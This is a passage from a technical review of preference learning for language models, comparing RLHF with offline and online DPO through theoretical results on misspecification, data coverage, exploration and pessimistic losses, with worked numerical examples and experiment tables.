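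Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a margin that the policy has to exceed. They first tested it with a reference policy damaged by fine-tuning on rejected responses from 20% of the data. Starting from that policy, their method had a length-controlled win rate of 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers, compared with 17.2% for DPO. Starting from the ordinary reference policy, and with a different judge, the win rates were 26.6% and 25.1%. A margin may well help when the reference is poor. But none of the compared policies was trained by reinforcement learning on a learned reward, so the experiments can't show whether DPO and RLHF diverge.

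### When the model classes are too weak

Realisability is the condition most likely to fail in practice, because developers choose models of limited size. Shi and colleagues (ICML 2026) drop this condition but still assume unlimited labels and exact optimisation. They compare policies by the KL-regularised objective $J$ under the true reward.

A small example shows how their four cases differ. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: short, medium and long. The medium answer breaks off mid-argument and has a reward of −1, while the other two have a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and $\beta=0.1$. A weak policy can only shift probability towards longer or shorter answers, by multiplying the three reference probabilities by 1, $e^\theta$ and $e^{2\theta}$ and normalising. A weak reward model can only score the three answers 0, $w$ and $2w$.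 The table gives $J$ for each method, and higher is better.

| Which class is too weak | RLHF | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Policy | −0.11 | −0.33 | −0.11 |
| Reward | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Both, in the same way | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.11 |

When neither class is too weak, all three methods almost eliminate the medium answer and divide the probability between the other two.

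When the reward class is adequate and only the policy class is too weak, RLHF learns the correct reward and then finds the best available policy, which here produces almost only short answers or almost only long ones. Offline DPO fits the implicit reward to comparisons between reference responses. Long and short answers each beat medium ones 73% of the time, so the pushes towards longer and shorter answers cancel. DPO therefore leaves the reference policy unchanged and keeps producing medium answers, the worst kind, a third of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that whenever only the policy class is too weak, RLHF is never worse than DPO and is sometimes strictly better.

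The result reverses when the reward class is too weak but the policy class is not. The best straight-line fit to the rewards is flat, so the reward model scores all three answers equally and RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO, which has no separate reward model, reaches the optimum. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO is never worse than RLHF when only the reward class is too weak.

Nika and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their analysis, a reward class that misses the true reward by up to $\epsilon$ adds up to $2\epsilon$ to RLHF's error, and more labels do not reduce this. For DPO, they bound the extra error by either $2\epsilon$ or $\beta$ times a KL divergence between the optimal policy and its best log-linear fit, whichever is smaller. They argue that a developer can shrink the second term by lowering $\beta$, but this works only if the divergence stays bounded. A reward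 misfit of $\epsilon$ becomes a misfit of $\epsilon/\beta$ in log-probability, so the divergence may grow as fast as $\beta$ falls.

When the reward and policy classes are both too weak, the outcome depends on how they relate. If the implicit rewards that the policy class can express are exactly those in the reward class, RLHF and offline DPO fit the same functions to the same labels and reach the same value of $J$. If one set strictly contains the other, neither method has a consistent advantage. Whichever class is larger, Shi and colleagues construct some problems where RLHF does better and others where DPO does.

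Online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO when the two classes match. Suppose the policy in the example starts out slightly more likely to produce long answers than short ones. Its samples then yield more comparisons between medium and long answers than between short and medium ones. These comparisons no longer cancel out, and training on them shifts the policy further towards long answers until it produces almost nothing else. The implicit reward is still wrong about short answers, but the policy hardly ever produces them. The gain comes from fresh labels on the policy's own responses. A weak reward model refitted to the same comparisons would make the same correction, so the result supports new data over old data, but not DPO over RLHF with repeated relabelling.

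Fresh labels can also help the weak policy in the second row of the table, but not always. Shi and colleagues give a numerical example in which RLHF with the correct reward remains strictly better than online DPO. They use a sampler called PILAF, which mixes two kinds of pairs. Some pairs come from the current policy. In the rest, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference and the other from a version pulled back towards it. When the implicit reward is close to the true one, this sampler makes the online DPO gradient nearly proportional to the gradient of $J$. The remaining discrepancy depends on the square of the misfit between the two rewards, and this misfit does not vanish if the policy class is too weak.

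Gopalan and colleagues (2026) also study DPO as an estimator of the reward, in concurrent work that Shi and colleagues describe as a geometric account of why DPO is not an ideal estimator. In statistics, a failure of realisability is called misspecification. A misspecified estimator still converges as labels accumulate, but its limit depends on how often each comparison occurs. If annotators in the weak-policy example compare medium with long answers twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, DPO makes long answers about 14 times as likely as short ones, although no preference has changed. With a realisable class, the same change in the data would not change the optimum. The weak reward model is also sensitive to how often each comparison occurs.

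Shi and colleagues tested their cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of answers. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. For the weak policy, they froze the first half of the network's layers. RLHF used the harmlessness model as its strong reward; for the weak reward, they trained a model on the dataset's safety labels, updating only the last block and the output layer. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

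RLHF did better than online DPO with the true reward and a weak policy. With a weak reward model, online DPO did better whether the policy was weak or fully trainable. With the true reward and a fully trainable policy, RLHF gained a clear advantage as the researchers raised the reward scale from 0.4 to 4. This fits their analysis of the sampler, in which the gap between the online DPO gradient and the gradient of $J$ can grow with the reward range.

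These results go in the direction the theory predicts, but they test it only loosely. Freezing layers makes a model less flexible, but the experiments don't establish that the frozen model's class excludes the optimum or that the fully trained model's class contains it. They also compare RLHF with online DPO, not offline DPO. Online DPO trained on prompts alone, so the labels on its new responses had to come from the harmlessness model that also served as the true reward. The weak reward model learned from a fixed set of labels from elsewhere. Its poor results could therefore reflect its limited capacity, the mismatch between the two sets of labels, or the lack of fresh labels.

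## The view that fixed data cover too little

One explanation for why RLHF and DPO produce different policies from the same labels is that a trained policy can produce many responses unlike any that annotators compared. On this view, offline DPO does worse because nothing in its training corrects the policy's behaviour on those responses. On-policy sampling can correct it by showing, without any labels, how far the current policy has moved from the reference policy. Annotators can also judge the samples, which adds information about the reward. Standard RLHF gets only the benefit of staying near the reference because its labels are fixed, while online DPO gets new information about the reward.

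### A KL penalty on the policy's own responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and annotators compare only the first two. The first has reward 1, the second has reward 0, and $\beta=1$. With unlimited labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the first response is $e\approx2.72$ times as likely as the second. The loss does not depend on the probability of the third. The table shows two policies that minimise the loss.

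| | First response | Second response | Third response | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Policy A | 0.658 | 0.242 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Policy B | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.900 | 1.77 |

Policy B gives the unjudged response 90% of the time. If that response has a true reward of 0, the KL-regularised objective is 0.56 for A and −1.70 for B, and the best possible value is 0.57.

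DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but its loss evaluates the policy only on labelled responses. RLHF computes the penalty on responses that the policy generates. A policy that moved towards B would sample the third response most of the time and incur a penalty of $\log 9\approx2.2$ each time. RLHF would end up at B only if the reward model scored the third response at about 5, far above the labelled responses' scores of 1 and 0. If all the reward model's scores lie between 0 and 1, RLHF gives the third response a probability between 0.06 and 0.14.

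Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this difference into a theorem. They define global coverage as a limit $C_{\text{glo}}$ on how many times more likely any policy can make any response than the reference policy does. Local coverage is the same kind of limit, $C_{\text{loc}}$, but applies only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, the suboptimality is at most of order

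$$C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO},\qquad\qquad C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for RLHF}.$$

RLHF can use the smaller number because its policy can't move too far from the reference policy. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so its value on the learned objective is at least $-R'$. The RLHF policy maximises that objective, so its average score minus its penalty must also be at least $-R'$. Since its average score is at most $R'$, its KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bound is 20.

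To show that DPO needs global coverage, Song and colleagues use an example with three responses, the third of which the reference policy never produces. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is too low by 0.1 on each of the other two, and $\beta=0.1$. Each then gets $e^{-1}$ times its correct probability, and the third response gets the remaining 63%. The KL divergence is infinite, even though the reward error is small on the responses the reference policy produces. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence is finite. But if a 200-token response has a reference probability of $e^{-1000}$, $C_{\text{glo}}$ can be as large as $e^{1000}$.

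The separation depends on the reward model's scores being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same example if the reward model could give the third response an arbitrarily high score. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because developers routinely clip or normalise scores, while DPO has no natural equivalent. They also show that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if it considered only policies within the same KL divergence of the reference. A separate reward model is therefore only one way to control the policy on unlabelled responses.

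Local coverage can also be poor, because even a small KL divergence allows enormous probability ratios, as in the earlier example of heavy-tailed scores. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that $C_{\text{loc}}$ is reasonably small. They conjecture that standard RLHF, unlike pessimistic methods, needs data that cover more than the best policy.

### What DPO does with unlabelled responses

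Song and colleagues prove that some policies with a low DPO loss are bad, but this doesn't mean training will find them. If the policy in our example has a separate parameter for each response, gradient descent from the reference ends at about (0.666, 0.245, 0.090), close to policy A.

Language models share parameters between responses, so training on some responses changes the probabilities of others. Suppose the policy can only multiply the reference probabilities by $e^{\theta\phi}$, where the feature $\phi$ is 1 for the first response, 0 for the second and 5 for the third. Fitting the labels gives $\theta=1$ and the policy (0.074, 0.027, 0.899), which is almost exactly B. This policy is optimal if the reward is proportional to the feature, since the third response then has a reward of 5, but it is bad if the feature is the number of citations and the third response has five invented ones.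 A linear reward model using the same feature would extrapolate the same way, so RLHF would produce the same policy unless the developer clipped the scores.

This extrapolation can help explain why DPO often improves a model while lowering the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its dataset. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can lower the probability of every response in the data while raising that of the best response, which the data don't contain. The proof assumes a log-linear policy and labelled responses whose features cover the relevant directions. A fall in the probability of preferred responses therefore doesn't by itself show that DPO has failed.

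### Adding unlabelled samples to DPO

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) to give DPO the control that RLHF has. At each step, the algorithm computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs and samples responses from the current policy to estimate the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference. It then updates the policy to lower the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times this divergence. HyPO needs no reward model and no labels for the sampled responses. In the three-response example, even a tiny $\lambda$ breaks the tie between A and B. Of all the policies that minimise the DPO loss, (0.650, 0.239, 0.110) has the smallest KL divergence.

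They tested HyPO on summarising Reddit posts, with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's lower KL divergence is expected, since it penalises KL divergence directly. Its higher win rates are better evidence that unlabelled samples help, although the standard deviations for the smaller model were about 2.5 points. When Song and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes through the data, HyPO also kept it closer to the reference policy than DPO did.

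In a general chat experiment that trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the original model. On MT-Bench, a multi-turn benchmark scored out of ten, the original model averaged 8.10, HyPO 8.09 and DPO 7.75.

HyPO still did worse on summarisation than PPO did in published results. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that coverage may not fully explain RLHF's advantage, and suggest that a learned reward function may generalise better.

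### How fresh labels improve coverage

Song and colleagues' theory treats coverage as a fixed property of the reference policy, but coverage can improve during training if fresh labels are collected. Kim, Yun and colleagues analyse this process for online DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (ICML 2026). In their setup, training proceeds in rounds, each using only a new batch of labelled pairs and keeping the original reference policy.

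The policies are log-linear, with weights $\theta$ of length at most $R$, and the optimal policy has weights $\theta^*$. Kim and colleagues measure coverage by comparing how much the features of responses vary under the sampling policy and under the optimal policy. A coverage number $C$ of 100 means that, in the worst-covered direction, the variance is 100 times smaller under the sampling policy than under the optimal policy. Labels on the sampling policy's responses then provide about a hundredth as much information about that direction as labels on the optimal policy's responses would.

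Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage number of any policy whose weights are within distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. It equals 1 at $r=0$ and is at most $e^{2r}$. If the current policy is within $r_k$ of the optimum, then $n_k$ new labels bring it to within a distance $r_{k+1}$ that satisfies, leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{C(r_k)}{n_k}.$$

A smaller error improves coverage, and better coverage further reduces the error in the next round. Suppose $C(r)=e^{2r}$, the reference starts at a distance of 3, each round has 403 labels and the omitted constants equal 1.

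| Round | Coverage number during sampling | Error after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.053 |

Four rounds take about 1,600 labels. If all the labels came from the reference policy, the coverage number would stay at 403, and reaching the same error would take about 145,000 labels.

Kim and colleagues summarise their result for online DPO as $C\ln(1/\epsilon)$ labels, where $C$ is short for $C(R)$ and $\epsilon$ is the error in the policy's weights. They also prove that learning from the reference policy's responses alone takes, in the worst case, at least on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ labels. Ignoring constant factors, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $C=1{,}000$ give 2,300 labels online and 100,000 offline.

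The full theorem is less favourable to online DPO. The online total is the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\epsilon)$. With $R=5$, $C=1{,}000$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, these terms are 2,500 and 3,900, so the simpler formula is roughly right. At $\epsilon=0.01$, they are 250,000 and 6,200, so the online total is about 250,000 labels, compared with 10 million offline. At high precision, both methods need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ labels, but online DPO needs fewer by a factor of $C/R^2$, which is 40 here.

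This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, with a second round of fresh labels, poor coverage adds to the number of labels needed instead of multiplying it. Kim and colleagues show that ordinary online DPO can nearly match this result. They also find that, if coverage worsens quickly enough with distance, it is better to start with a large batch, shrink the batches as coverage improves and finish with one batch large enough for the desired precision, instead of keeping batch sizes constant.

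The offline lower bound applies to every method that learns only from labels on the reference policy's responses. This includes standard RLHF with a fixed reward model, however many responses it samples during training. Kim and colleagues' result therefore distinguishes methods that use fixed labels from those that collect new ones, rather than DPO from standard RLHF. If another model wrote the labelled responses, the bound depends on that model's coverage, which may be much better.

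### What the fast rate requires

The first batch needs on the order of $C$ labels to get the process started, and in the worst case $C$ grows exponentially with $R$. If $\beta=0.1$ and rewards are of order 1, $R$ is about 10 and $C$ could be as high as $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Kim and colleagues point out that $C$ may be much smaller for real features, but nobody knows its value for a language model in advance. The theorem's explicit constants increase the requirement further. With 100 features and an error that halves each round, they multiply $C$ by about three billion, even when the features are spread as evenly as possible. The theorem is useful for comparing rates, but a developer couldn't use it to choose a batch size.

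The labels must also reflect the preferences the developer cares about. Kim and colleagues assume an annotator whose choices follow the true Bradley-Terry probabilities. If a language model or reward model supplies the labels instead, the policy converges to that model's preferences, including its mistakes.

In their summarisation experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model learned from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model over five rounds. Offline DPO made five passes through the data from the first round, so both methods had the same annotator and the same initial pairs. Over five runs, online DPO improved considerably, while offline DPO levelled off and got worse after its first pass. Using the same annotator makes the comparison fairer, but online DPO still received five times as many distinct labels, and offline DPO might also have improved with that many labels on the initial policy's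 responses.

For general chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the UltraFeedback prompts, with another reward model as the annotator. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0% before training. Online DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds, and offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes. Fresh labels therefore added about four points by the end, although online DPO's first-round score was slightly below offline DPO's final score.

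Repeated training also requires a fixed reference policy. Some iterative algorithms penalise distance from the previous round's policy, so each round adds the full effect of the reward again. After $K$ exact rounds, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}e^{Kr/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$ and a reward difference of 1, five rounds multiply the odds by $e^5\approx148$ instead of $e\approx2.7$. REBEL is one such algorithm, and it regresses the policy's log-ratios on reward differences. Kim and colleagues found that it peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Their version, which corrects for the accumulated reward, reached 44.1% in the fifth. The difference is small, but in the direction the formula predicts.

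### Searching for responses that the policy rarely produces

Sampling from the current policy can't reveal much about a good response that the policy almost never gives. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, made an early version of this argument against the standard methods. They noted that offline PPO and offline DPO need preference data that cover the whole space of prompts and responses uniformly, which is unrealistic because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. They proposed collecting labels in rounds, using one policy to pursue high reward and variants of it to explore. One of their methods, starting from a seven-billion-parameter model, reached a 34.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

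Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, show that online DPO can perform badly without deliberate exploration. In their example, there are only two responses, and the reference policy gives the better one a tiny probability. For small $\beta$, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. At $\beta=0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds. Because the algorithm samples only from its current policy, it may never sample the better response, and then it gets no data that would make that response more likely. Xie and colleagues note that RLHF with PPO fails in the same way, even though it samples on-policy.

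This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' fast rate, because in Xie and colleagues' example $C$ is exponentially large and the first batch would have to be too.

The usual remedy in reinforcement learning is optimism. The learner acts as if uncertain options were as good as the data allow, so it either earns a high reward or finds out that it was wrong. Xie and colleagues' method, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), adds one term to the DPO loss:

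$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i).$$

The $\tilde y_i$ are the responses from the reference policy used so far. Minimising this term lowers their probability, which shifts probability to responses that have appeared less often. The DPO loss limits this shift by requiring the policy to fit the existing labels. In each round, the annotator compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. Sampling both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration, even when the reference policy has good coverage.

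This counts as optimism because giving familiar responses a low probability, without changing their estimated rewards, amounts to assuming that there are better responses elsewhere. The optimal policy satisfies $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})=r-V$, where $V$ is the highest achievable value of the regularised objective for the prompt. If $r$ is unchanged, a low probability for familiar responses implies a high $V$.

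In the three-response example, XPO's extra term has the opposite effect to HyPO's. Suppose the reference responses sampled so far are the first two, in equal numbers. Their average log-probability is −0.92 under policy A and −3.12 under policy B, so XPO favours B. Policy B would then produce the third response 90% of the time, and the annotator's comparisons with reference responses would soon show whether it is any good. Favouring B is sensible if fresh labels are available, but deploying it without collecting them is dangerous, so staying near the reference is safer when the labels are fixed.

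Xie and colleagues prove that XPO's suboptimality after $T$ comparisons is at most of order

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

up to logarithms. $R_{\max}$ is the reward range, $V_{\max}$ is a limit on the size of the implicit rewards and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverage number of the best possible data distribution, which needn't resemble the reference policy. In the two-response problem it is at most 2, however unlikely the better response is under the reference. Optimism therefore removes the exponential dependence on $1/\beta$, but not the one on the reward range.

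Xie and colleagues tested XPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using three rounds of labels from a preference model. XPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4%, compared with 27.3% for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of chat responses, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO scored 24.9. They warn that changing the random seed can shift these results by three to four points, so the experiment doesn't establish that optimism helps a real language model.

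### Informative comparisons

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, argue that optimism can lead to the wrong comparisons. A preference label provides information about the difference between two rewards, so exploration requires both sampling an uncertain response and comparing it with the right alternative.

One of their examples concerns value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), an algorithm by Cen and colleagues that also uses optimism. Three responses have rewards 1, 0 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. If VPO measures its uncertainty relative to the first response, its optimism favours the other two, because it is uncertain how they compare with the first. But VPO samples both members of each pair from its current policy, so it keeps comparing the second response with the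 third and learns nothing about how either compares with the first. Even though the reference policy covers every response well, with probability at least 16% VPO stays at least 0.5 below the optimum until round $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the upper limit on rewards. With $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

XPO avoids this problem by taking one response from the reference policy, but that response may be so bad that it almost always loses. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference policy nearly always gives a response with reward 0, and the other two responses have rewards $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}-2$. If $r_{\max}=10$, these two beat the bad response 99.995% and 99.966% of the time. It takes thousands of labels to detect that difference, whereas comparing the two good responses directly would show the better one winning 88% of the time. Li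 and Yan prove that this sampling scheme can stay suboptimal for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with $r_{\max}$, if the reference policy is poor enough. The proof guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01, with probability at least 1/64. The result is consistent with the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ in Xie and colleagues' bound.

Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The standard of comparison improves with the policies, so the labels remain informative. The total regret over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or about $T^{0.52}$ at $\beta=0.1$, and depends only polynomially on the other quantities. But one of these is the number of possible responses, which is enormous for a language model. The analysis also covers only a single prompt and doesn't use features to generalise between responses.

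### What exploration can't avoid

Fewer labels don't necessarily mean less computation. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count both the judgements that a learner requests and the responses that it samples from the model. They study log-linear policies and learners that have access to the model only through sampling. Good coverage isn't necessary for using few labels, as XPO shows. But the number of sampled responses must, in the worst case, be at least of order

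$$\min\left\{\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\ e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}.$$

Suppose one response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, and the reference policy gives the good one with probability one in a million. At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy gives it 99.8% of the time, so the first term is about a million. The second is about 485 million. A learner therefore needs on the order of a million samples, however it chooses which ones to label, which is about as many as it takes to find the good response by chance.

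Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, nearly achieves this limit. It generates many responses from the reference policy and uses them to narrow the search to a manageable set, so it needs few labels. Its computation grows polynomially with the coverage number. The distribution it samples from doesn't have to match any single policy in the class. Foster and colleagues prove that exploration limited to log-linear policies, as in XPO, can't in general be both label-efficient and computable in polynomial time, even if the running time may grow polynomially with the coverage number. Xie and colleagues had already acknowledged that XPO's extra term makes the optimisation problem non-convex.

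In these results, the pretrained model's role is to make good responses likely enough to be found. Labels can make a rare good response common, but a learner that finds responses by sampling must first sample it. Under further assumptions about how the policy represents values, Foster and colleagues show that exploring token by token can replace coverage of whole responses with coverage of individual tokens. The improvement could be huge, since a policy that makes each of 200 tokens twice as likely as the reference does makes the whole response $2^{200}$ times as likely.

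### Designing the comparisons before training

Kim and colleagues also reply that a developer can avoid the problem of fixed data covering too little by choosing the data. In their second algorithm, half of the pairs in each round come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that the developer computes before training.

That distribution comes from the theory of optimal experimental design. By a classical theorem, measurements with $d$ features can be distributed so that the uncertainty about every possible input is at most $d$, in suitable units. Kim and colleagues adapt this to preferences, where only differences between responses to the same prompt matter. They first find the most informative mix of responses for each prompt, then the most informative mix of prompts. Their version keeps the uncertainty about every response to every prompt at or below $d^2$.

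With this sampler, two rounds of about $dR^2/\epsilon^2$ labels each are enough, whatever the reference policy's coverage number. With $d=100$, $R=5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, that is 250,000 labels per round, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $\epsilon$ measures the error only in the directions in which the optimal policy's responses vary. Xiong and colleagues' exploration method takes on the order of $d$ rounds and computes a new exploration policy for each one.

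The fixed half of the data is mainly responsible for removing the coverage number. The same steps suggest that a single round of labels from the designed distribution would also avoid it, but would need roughly $d^3R^2/\epsilon^2$ labels. Sampling from the improved policy in the second round then reduces the number of labels by a factor of about $d^2$. So ordinary offline data fall short in this model because they come from a policy with poor coverage, and a fixed dataset drawn from a better distribution can be enough.

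Computing the design for a language model requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible responses to each prompt, which Kim and colleagues leave as a limitation. The method avoids Foster and colleagues' lower bound by solving this problem, because the bound assumes that the learner can find responses only by sampling. The features also have to be fixed and the reward linear in them. Otherwise, the most informative responses under the design may reveal little about the ones that matter. Kim and colleagues' language-model experiments test online DPO and reward distillation, but not the designed sampler.

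## The view that offline training suffices with the right loss and data

Defenders of offline training accept that a policy can drift towards responses that no annotator has judged. They argue that a better loss and better data can deal with this without new samples or labels.

Part of the case for offline training is practical. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) point out in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* that computing the policy's probabilities for stored responses takes less computing than generating new ones. Offline methods also involve fewer modelling choices and don't need an annotator available during training. The savings are largest for agents that use tools. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a web-research agent by reinforcement learning, and 50 updates cost about 350 US dollars in search fees, with each update taking 20 to 30 minutes.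 The bursts of searches risked hitting the limits of outside services, and such runs are hard to reproduce because the live web keeps changing.

The theoretical case starts with Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that much over-optimisation happens because existing algorithms use fixed labels badly, which they attribute to the KL penalty. The other possible explanation is that the labels contain too little information, in which case no algorithm could prevent over-optimisation.

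### A stronger penalty on rare responses

Huang and colleagues measure how well the reference policy's responses cover another policy by

$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

When the labelled responses come from the reference policy, this quantity is the square of the coverage coefficient in Tang and colleagues' bound. It equals 1 for the reference policy. For a policy that always gives a response to which the reference policy assigns probability 1 in 10,000, it equals 10,000, but the KL divergence is only $\log 10{,}000\approx9.2$.

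Suppose an estimated reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ on the reference policy's responses, once we have fixed the level of the reward. As in Tang and colleagues' bound, its average error on the responses of $\pi$ is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$, which for any $\beta>0$ is at most $\beta C^\pi+\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$. If $\hat J$ is the value of a policy under the estimated reward and $J$ its value under the true one, without penalties, then

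$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \hat J(\pi)-\beta C^\pi-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta}.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising $\hat J(\pi)-\beta C^\pi$ maximises a guaranteed value. This is pessimism, as in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's method, but without a search over a confidence set. A KL penalty doesn't give the same protection, because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while the possible error grows with the square root of that ratio.

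Up to constants, $C^\pi$ is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, so Huang and colleagues call their method chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO). To get a loss like DPO's, they have to write the reward in terms of the optimal policy. That fails with a chi-squared penalty alone, since the optimum may give some responses a probability of exactly zero. Adding the KL penalty back keeps every probability positive, and the optimum then satisfies

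$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+f(x),\qquad \phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

The function $f(x)$ cancels, as it does in DPO. The χPO loss is the DPO loss with $\phi$ in place of the logarithm and a limit on the difference between the two implicit rewards.

The KL-regularised policy gave the earlier one-in-a-million harmful response 99% of the time. Under the mixed penalty, with the same $\beta=0.1$ and the same estimated rewards (2.84 for that response and 1 for every other), the response's probability ratio $z$ has to satisfy $z+\log z\approx19.4$. So $z$ is about 16.6, and the policy gives the response about 17 times in a million. The mixed penalty limits a rare response that really is excellent in the same way.

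The main theorem assumes that annotators compare pairs of responses from the reference policy. With a suitable $\beta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to constants,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\pi^*$ can be any comparison policy, $R_{\max}$ is the reward range, $V_{\max}$ limits the differences between implicit rewards and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. Only the coverage of $\pi^*$ appears, for the same reason as in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's pessimistic bound. DPO's guarantees depend instead on the worst-covered policy in the class. In an example that Huang and colleagues construct, DPO's shortfall shrinks only as $1/\log n$ even at its best $\beta$, while χPO's shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, a million labels give 0.07 and 0.001.

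The guarantee requires the policy class to contain the optimum for the mixed penalty, and the bound still depends exponentially on the reward range. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C^{\pi^*}$, which a developer doesn't know. Choosing $\beta$ without it makes the bound scale with $C^{\pi^*}$ rather than its square root. Huang and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for reinforcement learning on an explicit reward with a chi-squared penalty, so the gain comes from the penalty, not from skipping the reward model as DPO does.

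They tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with three random seeds.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, where the difference between the two methods is smaller than the standard errors. χPO's advantage is that it still works in settings where DPO fails. This is partly due to the design of χPO, since the same $\beta$ restrains the policy much more than it does under DPO. A developer who already tunes DPO well would gain little from χPO on this task. The experiment does not include an online method for comparison.

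### Supervised fine-tuning as a form of pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues proposed a different repair in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), whose subtitle describes the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss as an implicit adversarial regulariser. In the form that Huang and colleagues give, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

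The second term favours policies that keep the reference policy's responses likely, as supervised training on those responses would. It is XPO's exploration term with the sign reversed, so it makes the learner pessimistic instead of optimistic. Increasing the average log-probability of reference responses amounts to choosing, from the rewards that fit the labels, one under which the best policy gains as little as possible over the reference.

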